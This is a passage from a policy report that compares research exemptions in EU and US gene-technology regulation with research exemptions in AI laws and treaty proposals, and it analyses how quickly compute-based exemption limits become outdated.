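A plant with two sets of chromosomes could therefore have up to 40 changes, and bread wheat, which has six sets, could have up to 120. The limits are supposed to reflect changes that occur in nature or through conventional breeding. They don't mark a point at which harm begins, and an inserted sequence of 21 letters isn't known to be more dangerous than one of 20.

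The last row is an override list. A plant bred to tolerate herbicides needs approval no matter how small the edit, because heavier herbicide use can harm the environment and encourage resistant weeds. The new exemption therefore excludes the kind of crop at the centre of the French lawsuit.

Developers need official confirmation that their plants qualify. Before a field trial, they must send DNA sequences and other evidence to a national authority, which has 30 working days to review them. Other governments and the Commission then have 20 days to object. Officials check only whether the plant meets the criteria and do not assess its risks. Once they have approved a plant, its conventionally bred offspring are exempt too. Seeds must carry an "NGT-1" label, and organic farmers may not use them.

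The Commission can amend the numerical criteria without a new law, but only in response to new knowledge about the changes that occur in nature or conventional breeding. It must publish a report, including a review of the scientific literature, showing that the old criteria no longer reflect these changes and that plants meeting the new criteria would remain similar to conventional plants in both their genetic changes and their potential risks. The European Parliament and the national governments in the Council then have two months to object, and may extend that to four. The Commission's power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Either can revoke it at any time.

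This ties revisions to evidence more tightly than Australia's criteria do, but it means the Commission could not amend the criteria just because an exempt plant turned out to be harmful. Officials would have to use food safety or seed law, both of which still apply to exempt plants. The Commission also cannot amend the list of excluded traits, so adding a third would take new legislation.

The exemption could still drift without any amendment. The regulation defines the breeders' gene pool to include species that breeders can cross using "advanced techniques", and its examples include rescuing embryos that would otherwise die. If breeders find ways to cross more distant species, the pool will grow and more plants will qualify.

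According to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. Nobody can use the exemption before that date, ten years after the ruling that prompted it. The Commission plans to adopt detailed rules in early 2028 on how to prove that a plant qualifies.

### The American exemptions that a court struck down

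In the United States, the Department of Agriculture regulates modified plants through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). Under its 1987 rules, a modified plant needed authorisation if the developer had used a plant pest, such as a disease-causing organism, to make it. This covered most modified plants at the time because the main method of inserting genes relied on material from plant pests. The rules lost much of their coverage as developers switched to methods that did not use this material, and APHIS acknowledged in 2017 that potentially harmful plants could go entirely unregulated.

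APHIS began revising the rules in 2004. Its first proposal, in 2008, drew more than 88,000 comments, and the agency withdrew it in 2015. A second drew only 203 comments in 2017, but APHIS withdrew that one too. The third became final in May 2020. It exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced, plants the agency had earlier judged to be outside its rules, and combinations of plant, trait and biological mechanism that it had already found to pose no plant-pest risk.

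Farming and environmental groups sued, and won on two points. In its *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California criticised the agency's reasoning but did not find that any exempt plant is unsafe.

One gap concerned the exemption for plants that conventional breeding could have produced. APHIS had argued that conventional breeding raised no concerns about plant pests, relying on a 1989 report that found its risks manageable. But a 2002 study by the National Academy of Sciences, also in the agency's files, had concluded that regulators should not assume that the risks of conventionally bred crops were acceptable. The final rule did not mention this conflict. The judge said APHIS could still disagree with the 2002 study if it considered the evidence and explained why.

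The other gap concerned noxious weeds, which are plants that can damage crops, public health or the environment. In 2017 APHIS had explained why its existing rules might miss a crop that genetic engineering had turned into a weed. Two reports by the department's auditors had also recommended using its powers over weeds. The 2020 rule left those powers out, and APHIS wrote that the existing weed regulations had worked well. It didn't explain why its earlier concerns no longer applied. In court its lawyers argued that the auditors' reports were superficial, but the judge would not accept a reason that the agency hadn't given when it issued the rule.

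The exemption for combinations of plant, trait and mechanism survived the same kind of challenge. Here APHIS had acknowledged the objections in the 2002 study and explained that 30 years of its own risk assessments supported the opposite conclusion. The judge deferred to that experience. An AI regulator in the United States should therefore publish the strongest evidence against each new entry, along with its reply.

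Even so, the judge struck down the whole rule, including the exemption that APHIS had defended successfully. The agency had asked him to remove only the faulty parts, but it made the request in a single sentence and didn't explain how this would work for the omission of weeds. A court is less likely to strike down a whole exemption list if each entry can work without the others and the regulator explains how.

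By then APHIS had exempted at least 99 plants. The judge applied his order only from 2 December 2024, and APHIS (2024) confirmed that its earlier responses and permits remained valid. A developer whose exemption was confirmed in November could therefore keep it, while a competitor with a similar plant had to follow the old rules a month later. APHIS had completed two more exemptions only weeks before the ruling, according to a note by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*. On 19 December, the agency announced that it would return to its earlier framework (Morrison Foerster, *An Insecure Future*, 2024).

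### How far the comparison with AI holds

The American and European exemptions for plants both assume that a plant needs no special control if breeders could have produced it anyway. A similar argument for AI would exempt research on any model no more capable than those already available to download. The objection in the 2002 study would apply here too, because showing that a new model is no riskier than existing ones doesn't show that the existing ones are safe. The reference point is also less stable for AI, because new models appear far more often than breeders are likely to find new ways of crossing distant species.

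Evidence of safety is easier to accumulate in gene technology than in AI research. Laboratories use essentially the same K-12 strain today as they did in 1980, so decades of experience with it are relevant to the next experiment. Under a fixed compute limit, a clean record for the AI models exempt in 2024 would be weak evidence that those exempt in 2030 are safe. An entry could therefore keep the same wording and have a long safety record even though the research it permits is new.

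Gene technology has also changed, as gene drives and gene editing show, but these were distinct, named techniques that officials could see coming and write rules for. Much of the progress in AI comes from many small improvements to data and training methods, so there may be no single event that prompts a regulator to review the list. AI also progresses faster, so a compute limit left unchanged for ten years, the time between the 2018 European ruling and the start of the new regulation, would be badly out of date.

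Better evidence was only one reason gene technology rules loosened. The EU's new regulation also cites competitiveness, sustainable farming and the difficulty of detecting edited plants. The 2018 ruling and the rules on gene drives tightened oversight instead. An AI regulator would probably face the same commercial pressure to extend its exemptions, but it could not assume that the risks of exempt work would stay the same while it decided.

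AI regulators could still list specific versions of open-weight models, much as Australia's table lists strains of bacteria. The weights of a published version don't change, so experience with it would accumulate as it has with K-12. The entry would also need conditions on what researchers may do to the model, because further training or better tools can give an old model new abilities.

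## Which AI laws and proposals already exempt research?

The European Union's AI Act exempts research without using a list. Three provisions, which lawyers usually call exemptions, exclude research from the law depending on what a model is for or whether its developer has released it yet. They don't set a limit on computation or name types of project.

The Act doesn't require a licence for research, so these provisions exempt researchers from other duties, such as documenting a model or managing its risks. Some of those duties don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated to October 2026, the Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

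### Research under the AI Act

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems and models, including their output, if they are developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (*Article 2*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, apply this test to medical research. If a university builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only in laboratory studies, the system is exempt. If a company develops a system to diagnose lung cancer and a university buys it purely for research, the system is not exempt, because the company did not develop it solely for research. The case is harder if the developers of a melanoma detection tool decide halfway through to use it only for research, because the Act doesn't make clear whether research must be the sole purpose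 from the beginning.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, even if the developer hopes to sell it. *Recital 25*, in the Act's introduction (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), confirms that this includes product-oriented research. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the exemption as covering everything from early experiments to training a base model and the later training that improves it. On that reading, the Act would not apply while a company trained a model, whatever the model's size.

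The exclusion can end before a public release, because "putting into service" includes a developer's own first use of a system for its intended purpose. A company may therefore lose the exclusion when its staff start using a new system for everyday programming, though Apollo Research notes that it is somewhat unclear how the Act treats internal use of general-purpose models.

The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", a phrase the Act only partly defines. Meszaros and colleagues imagine a device that records conversations in a hospital room and sends them to a laboratory, where a diagnostic system makes predictions that no doctor sees. This might still count as real-world testing because the system is doing what its developers intend. Checking the device's hardware in the same room would probably count as development.

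The third provision is part of the definition of a general-purpose AI model, a category with its own set of duties. The definition, quoted on the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *General-purpose AI models*, covers models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, except those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *Recital 97* adds that a developer who later markets such a model must then comply with the Act.

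None of these provisions clearly covers interpretability research on open-weight models. A researcher who downloads a company's model can't easily rely on Article 2(6), because the company did not build it solely for research. Article 2(8) and the definition don't help if the model is already on the market. This matters little now because the Act places few duties on someone who only studies a model. But a licensing law that copied the wording could exempt a company's unreleased model while requiring a licence to study one that anyone can download.

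### Can the law separate research from commerce?

Meszaros and colleagues argue that the Act treats research as separate from commercial work when the two are often mixed. Some public funders require universities to partner with a company, even on projects with no obvious application. Researchers may not know whether their work will lead to a product. It is unclear whether a research model loses its exemption retroactively if it later proves valuable. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) similarly argues that the exceptions often do not account for how AI researchers work.

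Organisations could also abuse the exemptions. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, worry that an organisation could use a risk-scoring model to decide whom to investigate and call this research into the model's outputs. The people under investigation might never find out. Meszaros and colleagues describe a developer who splits a diagnostic product into several systems, submits one for official real-world testing and secretly tests the others on the same live data. Both examples are hypothetical, and Meszaros and colleagues think such schemes would probably break the law.

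The difficulty of separating research from commerce mainly affects Article 2(6), which requires a "sole purpose". Article 2(8) avoids this problem by also covering commercial development. The same exemption would be too broad in a law meant to control dangerous training. The largest commercial training runs also take place before release, so it would cover most of the work the law was supposed to license.

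*What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) reports that no EU law defines research in its operative text. The European Commission has proposed a definition for data protection law that includes technological development and allows a commercial aim. Some amendments from members of the European Parliament would confirm that training and testing AI systems can be scientific research, while others would exclude AI development. The two members leading the work have also proposed opposing definitions. One follows an international template for research and development, and the other limits research to autonomous work in the public interest.

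Wyber expects that the result could become a reference point for other EU laws. If so, what counts as research under the AI Act could change without an amendment to the Act. Lawmakers amended other parts of Article 2 in 2026 but left both research exclusions unchanged. Researchers and companies have asked for guidance on applying the exclusions, especially in pre-clinical research and product development, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

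### California and New York

Two American states have laws that regulate the largest AI developers, and most research is too small to fall under them. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law has no exemption for universities, but few academic projects could come near 10^26 FLOP.

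New York's legislature was more explicit in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, which exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law. An exemption based on who does the work is easy to apply, but it would cover a university's riskiest project as well as its safest. Neither state requires a licence to train a model.

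### The tiers in the draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed system for deciding which AI research may go ahead. It sorts training runs by how much computation they use and has a lower limit for further training of existing models.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, monitoring, and only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist |
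| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, unless a carve-out applies |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

A developer whose training run crossed the first limit would have to give an international technical body all the training code, supervised access to all the data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either country could refuse. The technical body could also ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities. A university planning a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP would face the same procedure as a large company. The draft has no notification tier like Australia's.

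A laboratory that only did small training runs would still have to follow the rules on hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility, whatever its owner used it for. A department with 24 of these chips might have to move them, even if none of its experiments came close to 10^22 FLOP.

The limit is lower for existing models because of open weights. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Many are already public, but governments could still try to prevent large modifications. Smaller modifications would remain unrestricted. By the usual approximation, a researcher could train an existing 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 billion more tokens before reaching 10^22 FLOP. The resulting model could be far more capable than anything the researcher could train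 from scratch with the same computation.

The technical body could also create carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considered safe. The American and Chinese members of the treaty's governing council could each veto any carve-out. A carve-out could allow a training run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24. Officials would still be involved in both cases, so a carve-out would be more like an easier licence than an exemption. Many safety evaluations wouldn't need one, because running a finished model involves no training, but it would matter for evaluators who retrain a large model to find out what it could do.

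A separate article restricts research by subject. It covers better training methods and AI chips, advances in chip manufacturing, and methods for training outside monitored facilities. Officials would classify work in these areas as either controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or prohibited. Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, is unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. A team developing a medical model would have to check both the subject of its research and the size of its training run, because the two rules apply separately.

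### Approved methods and exempt activities

The AI Technique Whitelist would not give anyone permission to start work, although it looks like an exemption list. A developer who used only listed methods for a run of 5 × 10^22 FLOP would still need approval from both countries' inspectors. Developers would not need to consult the whitelist for runs below 10^22 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues use their list of methods to restrict work that already needs approval. Australia's table of approved bacteria and plasmids also lists technical components, but that table helps exempt work from approval. An AI regulator could use a list of methods the same way, for instance by exempting runs of up to 10^23 FLOP that used only well-understood techniques.

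The whitelist also helps with enforcement, because inspectors who found an unfamiliar method in a training run would have evidence of restricted research. But this could obstruct safety work. A researcher with a new way to make models more honest would have to get it onto the whitelist before trying it on a run above 10^22 FLOP, even though officials might want evidence from such a run before approving it.

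A whitelist that changed slowly would limit drift among the larger models, because developers couldn't use new methods to get more out of the same computation. It would not limit drift among the exempt models, those below 10^22 FLOP, because there the draft relies on its restrictions on research to stop people from inventing or spreading better methods. Those restrictions are much harder to enforce than a rule that inspectors can check on site.

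### How other proposals set their limits

Three other proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares also give figures: *Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

| Proposal | Licensing or monitoring of training begins | Ban on training begins | Computing speed at which licensing or monitoring begins |
|---|---|---|---|
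| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100 chips |
| *Building the Pause Button* | No figure | 10^25 FLOP | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100 chips) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100 chips) |

The proposals differ by a factor of 1,000 in how much compute a researcher could use before needing permission. Under the compute limits in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, a training run three times the size of DeepSeek-V3's would not need a license, while Scher and colleagues would ban it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, that difference corresponds to a little over six years of progress.

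The proposals also differ on changes to existing models. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, however little computation they use. A small experiment could therefore need a licence under that plan even if Scher and colleagues' compute limits would leave it unrestricted.

None of these figures is based on measured harm. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they chose low limits to leave a margin for better methods. They note that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have appeared harmless so far, but that this could change. Someone who thought the danger was further off could accept the same evidence and choose a much higher limit.

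### Where does restricted research begin?

The boundary around restricted research is harder to state than a limit on computation, and critics doubt that anyone has found a workable one. In an online discussion of the treaty draft, one commenter described the research rules as a committee that decides what counts as research towards general AI and then bans it. The commenter wanted a category that would be politically acceptable and still cover most of that research. Without one, a committee under pressure to relax the rules could appear to have drawn a good boundary when it had not.

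The same commenter suggested several tests, calling them bad ideas meant to prompt better ones. Researchers might have to name a narrow task in advance, such as predicting how proteins interact. Officials might ban a system if other researchers could copy it into a different field and it worked well there. Or developers might have to remove parts of a system to show that it depended on knowledge of one field. One of the draft's authors replied that they had no good answers on the details of the research article and might spend a couple of months working on it.

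The transformer, the design behind most current language models, shows why these tests are difficult. It was introduced in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages, so a committee might have treated it as a specific application and exempted the project. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. Trying the system in other fields would have revealed its importance, but only after the research was complete. A regulator could still use that test to restrict further work on a method, but not to prevent the original discovery.

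The treaty draft is ambiguous about research on models that are already trained. Its definition of frontier methods leaves out techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as better prompts, but its explanatory notes would prohibit advances in the algorithms that run a finished model if these made it more capable. A study of how to make existing models reason for longer could therefore be read as permitted or prohibited. Under the draft, officials would answer researchers' questions about the boundary and could adjust it. A laboratory could ask them before starting, though a clear exemption list would make that unnecessary.

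A related draft, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restricts more research. Its *Article VIII* covers any improvement to frontier methods that would make AI more capable or more efficient to develop or use, along with all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning. It doesn't separately exempt research on specific applications. This wording leaves fewer gaps for dangerous work but would also restrict modest efficiency improvements. Scher and colleagues restrict only significant or dramatic advances in training general-purpose models. Their approach is more lenient, but someone must judge how large an advance will be before the research takes place.

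### The First Amendment objection

In the United States, restrictions on research could also violate constitutional free speech protections. The main difficulty is prior restraint, which means blocking communication before it happens. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), whose co-author Aaron Scher also helped write the treaty draft, compares two policies that raise this problem to different degrees. The first would let officials classify AI research as secret, and the second would require official approval to train a model, release its weights or give customers access to it.

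Mark and Scher expect courts to treat secrecy rules for research as a "classic prior restraint". Courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional, and the government can justify one only by showing that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. That would be hard to show for a paper about a more efficient training method, because any harm would depend on what other people later built with it. Mark and Scher expect academic research to have strong protection and commercial research to have some, though perhaps less.

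The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, whose restrictions extend to information that private citizens work out for themselves. It doesn't settle the question, because when the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the restriction was constitutional.

Approval rules for models are more likely to survive a free speech challenge. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely partly on a non-binding 1990s case about Snuffle, an encryption program whose author needed an arms export licence to publish it. A district court accepted that software could be protected speech, but the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the machine instructions that people don't normally read.

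Even if the First Amendment did protect model development, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow approval rules as an "administrative" prior restraint, as long as developers can challenge decisions through fair procedures. They consider slow rulemaking a bigger obstacle. Congress would have to give an agency new powers, and the agency might then struggle to keep its rules up to date.

If they are right, an American exemption list would be legally safer as part of a licensing system for training than as part of a ban on research. The compute tiers in the treaty draft mostly control what people do with computers, but its article on research would also prevent them from teaching or publishing prohibited work. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could start with controls on publication and funding, but the two carry very different legal risks. The rule against prior restraint is meant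 to prevent restrictions on publication. Conditions on funding are usually easier to defend, and the NIH used them to control recombinant DNA research without a new law.

Mark and Scher also expect either policy's survival to depend on how specific it is. If an entry exempts training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP, researchers and judges can see what the law allows. An exemption for research that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities" leaves much more for officials to decide and would be harder to defend in court.

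## How fast does a fixed compute limit for exempt models go out of date?

A limit such as 10^22 FLOP is definite enough for a court to apply, but the models it exempts become more capable every year. How fast they improve depends mainly on the factor by which the computation needed for a given capability falls each year. Estimates of this factor range from about 2 to about 60. Training a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 under the limit would become possible after more than eight years at the low estimate and in less than a year and a half at the high one.

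### Why regulators count computation

Training compute is one of the few things people can know about a model before it exists. As Heim and Koessler explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a developer can easily estimate the size of a training run in advance, and an outsider such as a cloud company can check it without learning the developer's secrets. More compute also costs more money, so a limit leaves people with small budgets exempt. Compute is also a rough guide to capability, because training with more of it tends to reduce a model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts data, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable.

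Heim and Koessler treat compute as a rough measure of risk, since some large models are harmless and some small ones may be dangerous. They therefore want thresholds to work as an initial filter. A developer whose model crossed one would have to notify the government and test the model, and the results would help determine which precautions the model needed.

In Heim and Koessler's summary, Hooker (2024) questions training compute as a proxy for risk and warns that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. They reply that this criticism neglects the thresholds' limited role as a filter, which can be crude if a more precise test follows.

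This defence is weaker for an exemption list. The developer of a harmless model that crosses a testing threshold only spends some time and money, but if the same number defines an exemption, a dangerous model below it goes untested. Heim and Koessler leave such models partly to other laws. An exemption list could handle them with an override list or with lower limits for riskier subjects. For example, a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but set the limit at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

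Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a compute limit, regulators would have to test every new model, including thousands that foreseeably pose no danger, and that only the largest companies could afford the testing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) found that, in a database of notable models, those trained with 10^22 FLOP or less used about 1% of all training compute in 2021. A limit at that level can exempt many projects while keeping nearly all the computation regulated.

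### How long a limit lasts

Let K be the smallest amount of computation that anyone needs today to train a model with some capability. Let C be the limit for exempt training, and g the factor by which the computation needed falls each year. After t years, the same capability costs

K / g^t

Training such a model becomes exempt once this figure falls to C, which happens after

t = ln(K / C) / ln(g)

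DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is 300 times a limit of 10^22. If the compute needed to reach a given quality falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model of DeepSeek-V3's quality could be trained within the limit after about 5.2 years (ln 300 / ln 3 ≈ 5.7 / 1.1).

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Years until the equal of DeepSeek-V3 is exempt | Years until the equal of a 10^26 FLOP model is exempt |
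|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Anyone can already download DeepSeek-V3, so letting people train an equally capable model would add little risk. A regulator would care more about the same calculation for a model it considers dangerous. The last column uses 10^26 FLOP, the amount of training compute at which California's duties for developers begin.

If progress is fast, even a very low limit soon stops working, because the time it lasts depends only on the logarithm of C. Cutting the limit tenfold, to 10^21 FLOP, would add 2.1 years to each figure at g = 3, but only one year at g = 10 and seven months at g = 60. Every project between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP would also need a licence from the first day.

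People can also use the formula to test the rates. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024. At g = 60, developers should have been able to match it with 10^22 FLOP by about May 2026. If nobody has done so by the end of December 2026, two years after the release, the rate at that level of capability has in practice been below about 17.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Older estimates cluster around a threefold yearly drop in the compute needed for a given performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, quotes three of them. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4. Gundlach and colleagues got about 3 by isolating open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

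The usual source for the figure of 3 is a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which used models from 2012 to 2023 and focused on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The figure is best treated as a historical estimate, because developers have since put much more effort into post-training, the later stages that teach a model to reason, follow instructions and use tools.

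*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches a much higher figure from models released between 2023 and 2025, with post-training included. MIRI also published the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. The paper measures catch-up progress, which is how much less computation later developers need to reach a capability once one developer has reached it, whereas frontier progress is the extra capability that leading developers gain from better methods. Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on text written by the model they are chasing. A laboratory working under an exemption will usually be catching up, so the formula needs a catch-up rate.

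To estimate how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls, MIRI's analyst chose a score on an index that averages ten benchmarks. The analyst then found the models that had reached this score with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through their compute and release dates. Repeating this for other scores gave yearly rates with a weighted average of 57, which the analyst rounds to 60, and a median of 16.

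The rates for individual scores vary widely: 8.6 for a score of 20, 210 for 25, and about 30,000 for 45, from models released within seven months of each other. Leaving out the score of 45 would reduce the weighted average from 57 to about 25. So 60 is a possible value of g, but it depends heavily on the steep line for that one score.

In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic suspected that a few inefficiently trained models had driven the result. The analyst reran the numbers without Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The average fell to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still considered the estimates too high, partly because developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, but agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress. The critic then forecast that by September 2026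 someone would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a reduction of nearly 13× in a year. The analyst also thought this quite likely, and forecast about 20×, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2× and 200×.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess for the rate of about 10 with post-training included, and an 80% range from 2 to 50. The range is wide because companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and because models soon score near the maximum on any benchmark, which makes it hard to compare them over long periods. Statistical methods add further errors. One estimate assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that this could have made the result up to nine times too high. A simpler comparison implies a lower rate, between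 2 and 5. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took the same amount of compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a test of general knowledge.

### What the new figures on pretraining loss add

The most recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up, but it doesn't give a value for g. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, so a lower value is better.

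In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

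Multiplying the old rate of 3 by 7 and using 21 in the formula would be a mistake, because OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, since a company can reduce loss simply by training on a larger scale, which doesn't help a laboratory working under a fixed limit. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks larger-scale training explains much of the change. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had.

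There is also no constant exchange rate between loss and compute. Researchers often describe the relationship with a formula of this kind:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments, and E is a floor that scaling cannot get below. As a model's loss approaches E, each further reduction of the same size requires multiplying compute by a larger factor. A drop of 0.1 could therefore represent a much larger compute saving for a strong model than for a weak one.

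Some of the acceleration may come from how it was measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI used only a small set of test data and that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, but doubts that this explains the shape of the curve. A regulator who relied on a rate fitted to data ending in 2023 would be assuming that the rate was still the same in 2026.

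### Do small models improve at the same rate?

Exempt models are small, and evidence from small models points to slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. At that rate, a limit of 10^22 FLOP would exclude models as capable as DeepSeek-V3 for about nine years. But the experiment covered only public methods and pretraining, and its tests were fairly easy.

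Some innovations also help large training runs more than small ones. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Davidson points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that an innovation can even make small runs slightly worse. A rate of progress measured at a leading company may therefore overstate what an exempt laboratory gains from the same discoveries.

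A regulator who had to choose one value today could defend 10 more easily than 3 or 60. The estimate of 10 includes post-training, unlike most of the older estimates, and is close to what both sides of the argument over MIRI's analysis expected for a single year. But a limit designed around 10 should still be tolerable if the true figure is 2 or 50.

### What a count of training compute leaves out

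In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. At that ratio, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP would have nearly all the ability of one trained with 3 × 10^23. The ratio may be different for today's models, but the regulator still has to decide how to treat the larger model's compute, since most of the computation behind the small model took place in someone else's training run. Counting it would put almost any project that trained on text from a leading public model over the limit, while leaving it out would make the limit a poor measure of what the small model can do.

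Post-training causes a similar problem. Heim and Koessler report that it can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Yet fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and the largest typical case they knew of took 14%. They would count only pretraining compute, unlike the EU's AI Act, because the rest would barely change the total and many different developers may fine-tune the same model.

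That advice dates from 2024, and post-training has since become far more important. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models.

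*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) analyzed 19 open-weight reasoning models and estimated that, at the same pretraining loss, their scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress would have continued without any improvement in pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

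An exemption entry that counted only pretraining would let a laboratory do unlimited reinforcement learning on a small model. Counting all the training in the project would be safer. Heim and Koessler's practical objection is weaker here because each laboratory would only have to add up its own runs. The total would still understate some gains in capability, since a small amount of well-chosen post-training can improve a model a lot.

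Training compute also excludes the computation used to run a model. A reasoning model can write thousands of words of working before it answers, and a researcher can generate many answers and keep the best. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with 10^22 FLOP could therefore produce around 700 billion tokens before running it had used as much computation as training it, and none of that would count towards the limit. Transformer suggests that regulators could count this computation as well. That would be awkward for an exemption, because nobody knows in advance how heavily people will use a model. Cost limits heavy use to some extent, but MIRI's critic conceded that models do today's tasks so cheaply that the cost would hardly matter if one of those tasks were catastrophically dangerous.

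### Should the limit go up or down?

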